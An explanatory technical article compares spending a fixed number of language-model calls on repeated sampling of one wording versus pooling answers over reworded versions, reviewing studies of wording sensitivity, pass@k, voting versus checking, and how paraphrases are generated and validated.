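# Rewording a question versus resampling it: how to spend a fixed number of language-model calls

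## Two ways to spend a fixed number of model calls

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people get answers from it by giving it a question to continue. The same model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another that means the same. It may also give different answers to the same wording. Someone who can pay for several answers can draw them all from one wording, which researchers call repeated sampling. They can also spread them over several equivalent wordings and pool the results, which is called a reformulation ensemble. Every answer costs money and takes computing time, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same number of answers.

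*Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a school-level example about retirement savings. Lauren saves 20% of every paycheck. She earns $100,000 a year, plans for 20 years of retirement and wants to live on 40% of her current salary. How many more years must she work? Ignoring interest, she needs 20 × $40,000 = $800,000 and saves $20,000 a year, so the answer is 40. The researchers gave the problem to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, 40 times in its original wording. Only two of the 40 answers (5%) were right. The most common answer, at 20%, was 1.54 years, and the others varied widely, including 33.3, 14 and 120. The researchers then had the model reword the problem, so that the savings rate and the salary appeared side by side in the opening clause, and drew another 40 answers. All of them were right. The rewording left the arithmetic unchanged but raised the solve rate,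 the probability that one random answer to a given wording is correct, from about 5% to about 100%.

This is a showcase example, and over the whole problem set, large drops in the solve rate after rewording were about as common as large gains. The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, also dates from 2023, and newer models solve such problems easily. However, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that multiple-choice scores still shift when the answer options are reworded, in frontier models as well as small ones.

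### Why one text gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the conversion as

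$$p(\text{token } l) = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(u_{l'}/t)}$$

where $u_l$ is the score of token $l$ and $t$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the first has a probability of 73%. At 0.7, a common setting in the experiments below, it has 81%, and at 0.1 it has more than 99.9%. Low temperatures make the output more predictable and high ones make it more varied. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs simply take the highest-scoring token each time, which is greedy decoding.

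Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it because a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of poor candidates that are each improbable but together come up often enough to make a text incoherent.

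In practice, greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same question, although in theory it should always give the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, describes asking a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and the software changes that order with the number of requests a server is handling. Once the team installed routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. People who sample repeatedly set the temperature above zero to get varied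 answers, rather than relying on these rounding differences.

The variation matters more when the model writes out its working. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in ordinary language that lead to the final answer. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Asked for the answer alone, the model gave 27. When the prompt (the text the user supplies) included a similar problem with its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. At each step, a different random draw can change the rest of the solution, for better or worse.

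### Forty answers to one wording

Self-consistency turns this randomness to use. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it as a replacement for the single greedy answer. For a budget of N answers it runs as follows:

1. Give the model the question in its original wording, with a prompt that elicits a chain of thought.
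2. Draw N answers at a temperature above zero.
3. Discard the reasoning, keep the N final answers, and return the one that occurs most often.

In symbols, the output is $\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$, where $a_i$ is the final answer of the i-th draw and the indicator is 1 when $a_i = a$ and 0 otherwise. Repeated sampling is the broader term for drawing random answers to the same wording, however one later picks from them.

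Wang and colleagues reasoned that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, whereas faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. Their example asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. The greedy answer subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40 miles. Two sampled chains both reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first locating the second stop at mile 45. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, no better than counting all votes equally.

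The 74.4% comes from 40 answers and the 56.5% from one, so the result shows a gain over making fewer calls, not over another method using the same number. The gain also levels off. Wang and colleagues advise starting with 5 or 10 samples, which bring most of the improvement. After that, another sample from the same wording adds little, and a sample from a different wording might add more.

The method is still in everyday use. For example, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) applies it to medical questions, taking a majority vote over answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, with 20 samples per question for most of the models.

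### The same forty over several wordings

A reformulation ensemble divides the N answers among K wordings, which leaves M = N/K answers for each. A reformulation here means a new wording that someone, usually a language model, writes to have the same correct answer as the original. The procedure:

1. Produce K wordings of the question.
2. Draw M answers to each, as in repeated sampling.
3. Pool all K × M = N final answers and choose one, for example by majority vote.

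Zhou and colleagues fixed N at 40 and tried K = 1, 2, 4 and 8, so M was 40, 20, 10 or 5. Keeping N constant matters because an apparent gain from more wordings could otherwise come simply from having more answers.

If $a_{ji}$ is the i-th answer to the j-th wording, the vote returns $\arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}(a_{ji} = a)$. When K = 1, M equals N and the expression is the one that Wang and colleagues use. Self-consistency is therefore the reformulation ensemble with one wording, provided that wording is the original. When Zhou and colleagues report a result for K = 1, all 40 answers come from one reformulation rather than the original, so the result measures the effect of swapping one wording for another. Whoever builds the ensemble decides whether to include the original among the K wordings.

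### Older relatives

Image recognition used this technique first, under the name "test-time augmentation". A program makes several altered copies of a photograph, such as a mirror image and a few slightly shifted crops, runs the classifier on each, and averages the outputs. The alterations should not change the correct label, since a mirrored cat is still a cat, but the classifier's mistakes may differ from copy to copy.

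The idea goes back in language models at least to Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. BERT ranked Intel first when given "DirectX is developed by", but correctly ranked Microsoft first when given "DirectX is created by". Jiang and colleagues collected alternative phrasings from Wikipedia and made others by translating a phrase into German and back, which they compared to search engines adding related terms to a query. On a test of factual knowledge, hand-written phrasings scored 31.1%, the best single replacements 34.1%, and a combination of many phrasings 39.6%. They used training questions with known answers to decide which phrasings to trust, which someone with one new question cannot do. Repeated sampling would not have helped in that setting, because BERT's top-ranked word for a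 given blank is the same on every run.

Wang and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison with models that write out their reasoning. On GSM8K, Google's LaMDA-137B scored 17.1% with one greedy answer. Shuffling the worked examples in the prompt into 40 different orders, taking a greedy answer for each and voting raised the score to 19.2%. Voting over 40 sampled answers to one unchanged prompt raised it to 27.7%. Resampling did clearly better, but this was a weak test of rewording because the wording of the question never changed. The shuffled prompts were also decoded greedily, so they lacked the variety in reasoning that helped resampling.

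### Voting and checking

Both methods produce N answers, and there are two main ways to reduce them to one. The first is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer (strictly a plurality, since it need not have more than half). This needs no outside help. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested small models and found that letting a model choose among a fixed set of its sampled answers gave worse results than counting them. The second way is to use a checker, a procedure that can recognise a correct answer, such as a proof assistant, which verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, or a test suite, which runs a piece of code and inspects the output.

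With a checker, one correct answer among the N is enough. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, which many authors also call coverage. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and made it standard. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts, where solving meant that at least one attempt passed the tests. For a single problem with solve rate p, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out,

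$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

because all k attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$.

We don't know p exactly, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer. For Lauren's problem in its original wording, n = 40 and c = 2, which makes pass@10 about 44%; the simpler formula with p = 0.05 gives 40%. Both formulas assume that the answers are independent draws for the same prompt; *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points this out for the estimator. A reformulation ensemble doesn't meet this assumption, because p changes with the wording.

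Voting and checking can give opposite results on the same answers. Lauren's original wording produced eight answers of 1.54 years and two of 40, so it fails under a vote, but a checker would have picked out one of the two correct answers. The gap can also be wide over whole test sets. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 on a set of competition mathematics questions, using a small Llama 3 model. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Majority voting and trained scoring models, which have to pick an answer without knowing the right one, improved at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

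Variety also helps more when a checker can pick from many answers than when the model gets only one attempt. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100, since a failed attempt does no harm as long as another succeeds. Rewording the question is another way to add variety and could help for the same reason.

### What the comparison turns on

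N calls can produce either N answers to the original wording or M answers to each of K wordings. Which set gives the better final answer can depend on the wording the user starts with, as Lauren's problem shows. At the solve rates that Zhou and colleagues measured, 20 answers to each of her two wordings would include about 21 correct ones, and the vote would succeed where 40 answers to the original wording failed. But if the user had started with the better wording, the same split would have given about 19 fewer correct answers than using that wording for all 40 calls, with no benefit to the vote. Someone with a new question does not know whether they have started with the better wording.

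*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes between random error, which varies from sample to sample, and error caused by the wording of the question. Repeated sampling reduces the random error but leaves the wording error unchanged. Rewording replaces the original wording's error with an average of the errors from several wordings, which may be smaller or larger. It was larger in the paper's experiments, which tested robot controllers that act on written instructions, a very different task from solving arithmetic problems. The reworded instructions produced larger errors than the original, and pooling the results did not cancel them out.

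## How much answers depend on the wording

If a model gave the same answers with the same probabilities to every wording of a question, N answers spread over several wordings would be statistically equivalent to N answers to one wording. A reformulation ensemble can therefore help only where the solve rate, or at least the mix of wrong answers, differs between wordings by more than chance would produce. Many researchers have found that models change their answers when a question is reworded, but far fewer have checked how often the same models change their answers when asked the identical question again.

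### Stable averages, unstable questions

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put reworded questions to 13 models, ranging from GPT-4.1 to an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Two of their question sets were factual and two were mathematical. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks discarded those that seemed to alter the meaning. Each model gave one greedy answer per wording, and the researchers graded all the answers by the same rules.

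Average accuracy hardly moved. The average over all wordings was usually within 5 points of the score on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. Single questions were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% in the original wording and also 16.9% by majority over all wordings. Yet on 23% of the questions the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade. Correct answers lost on some questions were balanced by correct answers gained on others. (Some of the differences may be between a wrong answer and no attempt, which the graders counted separately.)

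On the GSM8K word problems, however, the average score over wordings was below the original score for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Some rewordings may have lost information, or the original problems may have been in the models' training data. In either case, moving calls away from the original wording lowered the average score.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found much larger swings in average accuracy among small open models. They tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using 500 examples from each, and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst of four prompt variants. On SST-2, where the model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, the gap was 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B, 8.4 for Phi-4-mini and 50 for Mistral-7B. The gap did not correlate significantly with parameter count on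 any benchmark (correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.47). A model's sensitivity to wording also varied between benchmarks. On the harder exam questions of MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B had the smallest gap of the ten models, at 1.4 points.

These gaps reflect more than rewording, because one variant added three worked examples and another reordered the instructions. When variants are scored on 500 examples, chance can also produce a gap of a few points between the best and worst of four, but not a gap of 50 points.

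### What chance alone would produce

Suppose that a model has the same solve rate p on every wording of a question. Two independent answers will still differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when p = 0.9 and 50% when p = 0.5. With k answers, the probability of getting a mixture of right and wrong is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

For six answers at p = 0.9, this comes to 47%. The highest share of questions with mixed grades in any test by Faghih and colleagues was just under 48%. Their questions surely differ in difficulty, so the match doesn't establish the cause, but it shows how sensitive to wording a model could appear even if all six wordings were equally good.

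Greedy decoding doesn't remove the problem, because a harmless change of wording can switch which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks and alter the rest of the solution, much as a new random draw would. One greedy answer per wording therefore can't show whether the solve rate changed. Measuring that requires sampling several answers to each wording, including the original.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) has the same gap. The number of distinct answers to a question grew with each of five added rewordings, but asking the original question six times at a temperature above zero would also make that number grow.

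In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) prepared ten paraphrases of each user query and had a GPT-4 model compare every response with its own. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 54.86% on the best wordings and 9.38% on the worst, but the researchers picked the best and worst separately for each query, after seeing the results. With the original and ten paraphrases, each query had eleven wordings. Eleven draws from a bell-shaped distribution span about three standard deviations on average, even if nothing distinguishes them. The standard deviation here was 15.61 points, so picking the extremes should produce a gap of about 45 points. That standard deviation reflects both wording and chance. The original wording scored 32.23%, close to the average of 29.18% over all eleven.

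Cao and colleagues also found that the worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. The overlap across all seven models was close to zero, so users cannot rely on a general list of bad wordings.

### Rewording measured against resampling

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, did draw several answers to each wording. They took theorems from the library of the proof assistant Lean, stated them in English and reworded them in up to eight ways, for example by turning √x ≥ 0 into 0 ≤ √x. Models had to answer TRUE or FALSE. For each model, they measured the share of theorems judged correctly in the standard wording for which at least one rewording led to a wrong answer. On 43 theorems that every model got right in the standard wording, this share ranged from 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

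To separate these flips from chance, they drew eight answers per item at a temperature of 0.7. They called a flip systematic if at most a quarter of the answers to the reworded theorem were right, and attributed it to chance if between a quarter and three quarters were. Among the theorems counted as known for each model, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip of either kind on 37.5% and a systematic flip on 35.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a flip of either kind on 12.8% and a systematic flip on 10.6%, so chance accounted for only about 2 percentage points for each model.

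This is good evidence that the solve rate itself can depend on the wording. However, the non-reasoning models had at most 20 tokens for their answer, which left almost no room for written working. Chance would probably play a larger part in the long worked solutions that self-consistency relies on. A model that failed one rewording of a theorem was also more likely to fail another, which limits how much a new wording can help.

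The contrast is even larger in robotics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that look at images of a robot at work and score its progress on a written instruction. Scores from ten repeated calls with the same images and instruction had an average standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, a variance about 33 times as large. However, the calls used the service's default settings. If those settings allow little randomness, the repeated scores would vary less than they would under deliberate sampling.

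Open-ended requests gave nearly the opposite result. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 responses from each of 42 models to 30 prompts and to four paraphrases of each prompt. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to the original and its paraphrases, so rewording added only a little variety beyond resampling. Similar responses may still differ in correctness, so this result doesn't directly show how rewording affects the solve rate.

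How the balance falls can depend on what one measures, even within a single experiment. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses to each. They modelled the score of response r from model m to prompt p as

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

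where μ is the overall mean, α the effect of the model, β the effect of the prompt, αβ the effect of a particular pairing and ε the variation between repeated responses. The variance divides as follows.

| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Pairing of model and prompt | 12.07% | about 11% |
| Repeated responses (chance) | 10.56% | 33.70% |

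Someone who has already chosen a model can ignore the first row. The prompt and its pairing with the model account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality, but only about 31% of the remaining variance in the number of ideas.

One cannot assume these shares hold for equivalent questions, because the task was creative and five of the ten prompts added a strategy, such as a creative persona or a warning against generic ideas. Only four made minor changes to the basic prompt, including a rephrasing and spelling errors.

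*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used closer paraphrases and found a smaller effect. The researchers measured how often five models that read both images and text gave in to user pressure on questions they had answered correctly without it. They tested several kinds of pressure, each worded in several ways. The standard deviation between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times that between wordings of the same kind.

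### Rewording as a baseline for other edits

Researchers often test whether a model treats men and women differently by swapping the gender in a prompt and counting the changed answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) added a control that reworded one sentence of each prompt and left the gender alone. On 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording. The difference was not statistically significant.

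They therefore have a model paraphrase the original prompt, changing about the same fraction of tokens as the edit, and test whether the edit shifts the answers more than the paraphrase does. The matching matters because heavier rewording changes more answers. For one medical triage question put to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%. The team also tried two simpler baselines, adding an irrelevant sentence and resampling the unchanged prompt ten times.

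Yang and colleagues re-examined a medical dataset whose creators had reported that models react to a patient's gender and style of writing. When they compared the edits with matched paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for exclamations and other colourful language given to the smaller of two Llama models. No gender edit had a significant effect. The method can detect a real gender effect, since in a separate test on biographies, changing a person's gender to female made "professor" measurably less likely relative to "nurse".

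Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 changed the answers significantly more than resampling did, but 12 of those 14 did not change them significantly more than paraphrasing did. This suggests that ordinary rewording also changes answers more than resampling does, which is what a reformulation ensemble needs. The evidence is indirect, because the team never tested the paraphrases against resampling and the two comparisons used different statistics.

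### Real disagreement or rigid scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the programs that grade the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% when a program picked the answer option with the highest probability. The standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5 when another language model read the written answers and judged their meaning. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

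Karmakar and Chatterjee traced one such failure. Their program took the first character of a response as the answer. When a prompt asked for reasoning first, responses began with words such as "Let" or "First", and measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Searching the same responses for phrases such as "Final answer" recovered 94% of the loss on average. The researchers left this prompt out of the gaps reported earlier. Their largest gap, 91.6 points on SST-2, may still contain some of this error, because it comes from a small DeepSeek model trained to reason before it answers.

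Better scoring removes many of the swings in average accuracy, but answers to individual questions still vary with the wording. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness stayed the same across templates for 73% of the questions, which the researchers took as a sign of stability, but it changed at least once for the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it changed for 48%. Answers also changed with the wording in the theorem tests, where the TRUE/FALSE format leaves even less room for scoring errors.

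The 27% figure also has no chance baseline. By the formula above, a model that solved each question 97% of the time under every template would give mixed results on 31% of questions over 12 independent answers. In addition, the templates changed the instructions and answer format, not the questions themselves. Rigid scoring has exaggerated the effect of wording, but the best evidence that some of the effect is real comes from the experiments that combined a fixed answer format with resampling.

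### Reasoning models

Newer models write long chains of thought before answering, and their average scores seem less sensitive to wording. Within the Qwen 3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models and long reasoning both made answers more consistent across wordings, although many still flipped. In the theorem tests by Thomas and Thomas, DeepSeek R1 failed on at least one rewording for 18.4% of the theorems it otherwise got right, and OpenAI's o4-mini for 10.0%. These figures include some chance variation because each model answered each wording only once. On a harder set of theorems, the same two reasoning models were the most consistent of the nine tested.

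Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another assigned an expert persona and a method, and another demanded only the letter. Ku did not reword the questions themselves. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 Ku could rule out differences of more than 2 points. But those two models scored about 98% or 99%, so they had almost no room to vary. Two small models that scored around 60% had more room, but their results were too noisy to rule out a 2-point difference.

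*Magenta* (2026) reworded all 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, while keeping the quantities and answers the same. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% for K2-Horizon-375B and from 80.0% to 70.0% for a related 7-billion-parameter model. These drops amount to one problem and three problems, respectively, and a second run on the original wording might also have produced them.

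More drastic changes to a question's text still affect some of the newest models much more than others. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 structural transformations to the text of earlier AIME problems. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. An ensemble would use natural rewordings instead of these transformations. For ordinary rewordings, the clearest sign of lower sensitivity comes from questions that the strongest models almost always solve, where extra calls help little. None of these tests compares rewording with resampling for a 2026 frontier model on questions that it solves only some of the time.

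## How equivalent versions of a question are made and checked

Language models wrote most of the rewordings in these tests, so the quality of the tests depends on the quality of those rewordings. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) counts two texts of any length, from a phrase to a whole document, as paraphrases if they mean the same thing, however much their vocabulary and grammar differ. Small edits can change the meaning. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice. "My chihuahua is sick" implies "my dog is sick", but the second implies the first only if the dog is a chihuahua.

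For an ensemble, only the correct answer has to stay the same, so a rewording could change Lauren's name in the retirement problem. Meaning drift occurs when a rewording changes the correct answer or drops information the model needs to find it.

### One faulty wording in a vote

Take this problem: "Nina buys 4 boxes of 8 pens. She gives 3 pens to each of her 5 friends. How many of the pens does she have left?" She buys 32, gives away 15 and keeps 17. Here are three sound rewordings and a faulty one:

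1. After buying 4 boxes with 8 pens in each, Nina hands 3 pens to each of her 5 friends. How many of the pens remain?
2. Each of Nina's 5 friends gets 3 pens from her, out of the 4 boxes of 8 that she bought. How many of these pens does Nina keep?
3. How many pens does Nina have left if she buys 4 boxes of 8 and gives 5 friends 3 pens apiece?
4. Nina buys 4 boxes of 8 pens and gives 3 of the pens to her 5 friends. How many of the pens does she have left?

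The fourth version omits the word "each", so Nina gives away 3 pens in total and keeps 29. The error is easy to miss because the sentence is fluent and contains all the original numbers.

Suppose a model gives 10 answers to each version. If it solves the sound versions 90% of the time, 17 gets about 27 votes and 29 gets about 10, so the faulty version does no harm. Now suppose the problem is hard for the model, so it solves the sound versions only 30% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely. Then 17 gets only about 9 votes. The faulty version needs one step fewer, so the model may well answer 29 all 10 times, and 29 wins. Forty answers to the original wording would have produced about 12 votes for 17, enough to win. A single bad rewording can do damage on the hard questions where people hope rewording will help.

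The data of Zhou and colleagues include a similar case. Howie buys 2 cupcakes each for himself, his teacher and 25 classmates, which makes 54. The reworded problem mentions vanilla and chocolate cupcakes and an equal amount for everyone, but no longer contains the number 2. The solve rate fell from 80% to 25%, and the most common answer became 27. The researchers list this as a rewording that lowered the solve rate, but it could equally count as meaning drift, because the model has to infer the 2 from the two flavours. Some of the sensitivity to wording that researchers measure is probably meaning drift.

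### Asking a language model for rewordings

The simplest way to reword a question is with a one-line prompt. Zhou and colleagues used "Paraphrase the following math problem", followed by the question. The same model reworded and answered each problem, so no gain could come from a second model's knowledge. However, the new version may be harder than the original.

To get better rewordings, they also showed the model eight examples of successful ones. They found these by rewording problems with known answers and keeping pairs where the rewording raised the solve rate by at least 30 percentage points. Because the solve rate is measured against the known answer, rewordings that changed the problem's meaning tend to be left out of the examples. The model can still change the meaning when it rewords a new question. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 search for a better paraphrasing instruction. The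 instruction it found worked about as well as the examples on the kind of algebra problem used in the search, but worse on GSM8K.

A program can request all the versions in one call or make a separate call for each. Requesting them together adds only one call per question, and the model writes each version with the earlier ones in its context. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) did this in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, which compared several ways of varying a question, mainly with the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* also requested five versions in one call. The model refused to reword 31 of the 53,966 questions, typically because they contained explicit language or content that triggered its safety training.

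Faghih and colleagues made one call per version and added a randomly chosen tip each time. Some tips were about structure, such as reordering the clauses or swapping in safe synonyms, and others were about tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. Separate calls make it easy to steer each version differently, but without steering, two calls may return nearly the same sentence.

A stronger model can also reword the question for a weaker one to answer. The stronger model may misread fewer questions, but any gain could then come from its understanding rather than from the variety of wordings. Stronger rewriters helped in three of four tests by Zhou and colleagues but gave no reliable benefit in tests by Kozodoi and colleagues.

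### Noise and translation

Adding character noise takes almost no computation and needs no language model. Kozodoi and colleagues swapped, inserted or deleted characters and added typing errors, so that "France" might become "Frnace". Each word had a 5% chance of being altered, with at most 10 changes per question. The program alters important and unimportant characters alike, so it could change a problem by turning 15 into 51. With four altered copies per question, the model's answers disagreed on 38.0% of competition mathematics problems, compared with 8.3% for four paraphrases. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the gap was much smaller (19.8% versus 13.5%). Damage to numbers and formulas would explain the large effect in mathematics, though the researchers did not test this.

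Translating a question into another language and back can also change its wording. Jiang and colleagues did this with short factual phrases, using German. The method fails when a literal translation means something different in the other language. In British English, "half seven" means 7:30, but the word-for-word German, "halb sieben", means 6:30. If a program asks the German version of a question about a train leaving at "half seven", the departure time will be an hour too early. Translating literally back into English would restore "half seven", so comparing the English texts would not reveal the mistake.

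### Changing the answer options

In multiple-choice questions, a program can leave the question alone and rearrange the options. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PRESENT*, did this with groups of five different models. Each model first answers the original question and assigns a probability to every option. The method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, so that option $o$ gets the score

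$$s_1(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \log p_i(o)$$

where $p_i(o)$ is the probability from model $i$. If at least four models chose the same option, the method returns the highest-scoring option and stops. Otherwise all five models answer two new versions. One keeps only the two highest-scoring options, relabelled A and B, and the other lists all the options in reverse order. The program translates the new letters back to the original options, rescales the probabilities to cover just the top two, and adds up their logarithms over both versions to get $s_2(o)$. The final answer is whichever of the two has the larger $s_1(o) + w\,s_2(o)$. The weight $w$, which the researchers chose on separate training questions, came out as 1.

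Reversing the options leaves the correct answer unchanged, unless an option refers to others, as "both A and B" does. Removing options is riskier, because if the correct answer came third in the first round, the shortened version has no correct option. The reversed version still includes that answer, but it can't be chosen because the final choice is limited to the top two.

On seven sets of 1,000 questions, the method raised average accuracy from 80.31% to 81.51% for a group of small models and from 86.67% to 87.46% for a group of larger ones. Resampling the disputed questions in their original form, which used slightly more input and output text, gave 80.79% and 87.16%. Changing the options beat resampling by 0.7 and 0.3 points. These margins are small, and the result may not carry over to one model answering many times, because the votes came from five models.

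The new versions also helped identify doubtful answers. Among the small models' answers to disputed questions, those that stayed the same after the reversal were right 53.6% of the time, compared with 27.6% for those that changed.

### Rewriting by formal rules

Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, rewrote theorems in the language of the proof assistant Lean, where commands called tactics turn one statement into another. They count two statements as equivalent if permitted tactics can turn each into the other.

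Both directions matter because a tactic can discard information. One of their examples replaces x > 1 with x > 0. For instance, the theorem that x² > x is true whenever x > 1 but false under the weaker assumption, since x = ½ would require ¼ > ½. A model could use all its calls on the new version without finding a proof, because none exists.

A one-way rewrite still cannot lead to a false result. Putting the rewriting tactics before a proof of the rewritten statement gives a proof of the original, and Lean checks the combined proof. A bad rewrite wastes calls but, unlike the faulty version of Nina's problem, never adds a wrong vote. This guarantee does not cover errors in translating the question from English into Lean.

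### Checking ordinary rewordings

For questions in ordinary language, the first safeguard is the instruction given to the model that rewords them. Kozodoi and colleagues told it to leave the answer options, the required output format and any references to images unchanged. The instructions in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also require the model to preserve numbers, formulas and units and to keep the question in its original language. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) describes a test that reworded only the question and kept the options word for word, so the letter of the correct answer stayed valid.

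Rewording the answer options as well as the question can cause small problems. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, one question asks which two terms people use to describe weather. A model changed the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected that the new option, though a correct paraphrase, no longer consisted of two terms.

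Models do not always follow instructions, so some researchers check the output. The multilingual study compares the numbers in the two texts and generates a new version if they differ. This check would catch the missing 2 in the cupcake problem but not the error in Nina's problem, where only the word "each" is missing. It can also reject a correct rewording that changes 12 to "a dozen".

Faghih and colleagues used two tests to check that each rewording kept the original question's meaning. First, GPT-4.1-mini judged, YES or NO, whether the two versions were interchangeable. Then a smaller model tested for entailment, which means that one text must be true if the other is. It tested both directions because a version that drops a condition may follow from the original without implying it. A rewording had to score at least 0.75 in each direction to be kept.

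Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs of questions. The last column below is 100% minus their rate of agreement with the automatic checks. It estimates meaning drift, assuming that all the pairs had passed those checks, as the researchers' discussion suggests.

| Question set | Pairs judged | Agreement with people | Implied drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 380 | 92.4% | 7.6% |
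| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 180 | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 460 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 232 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

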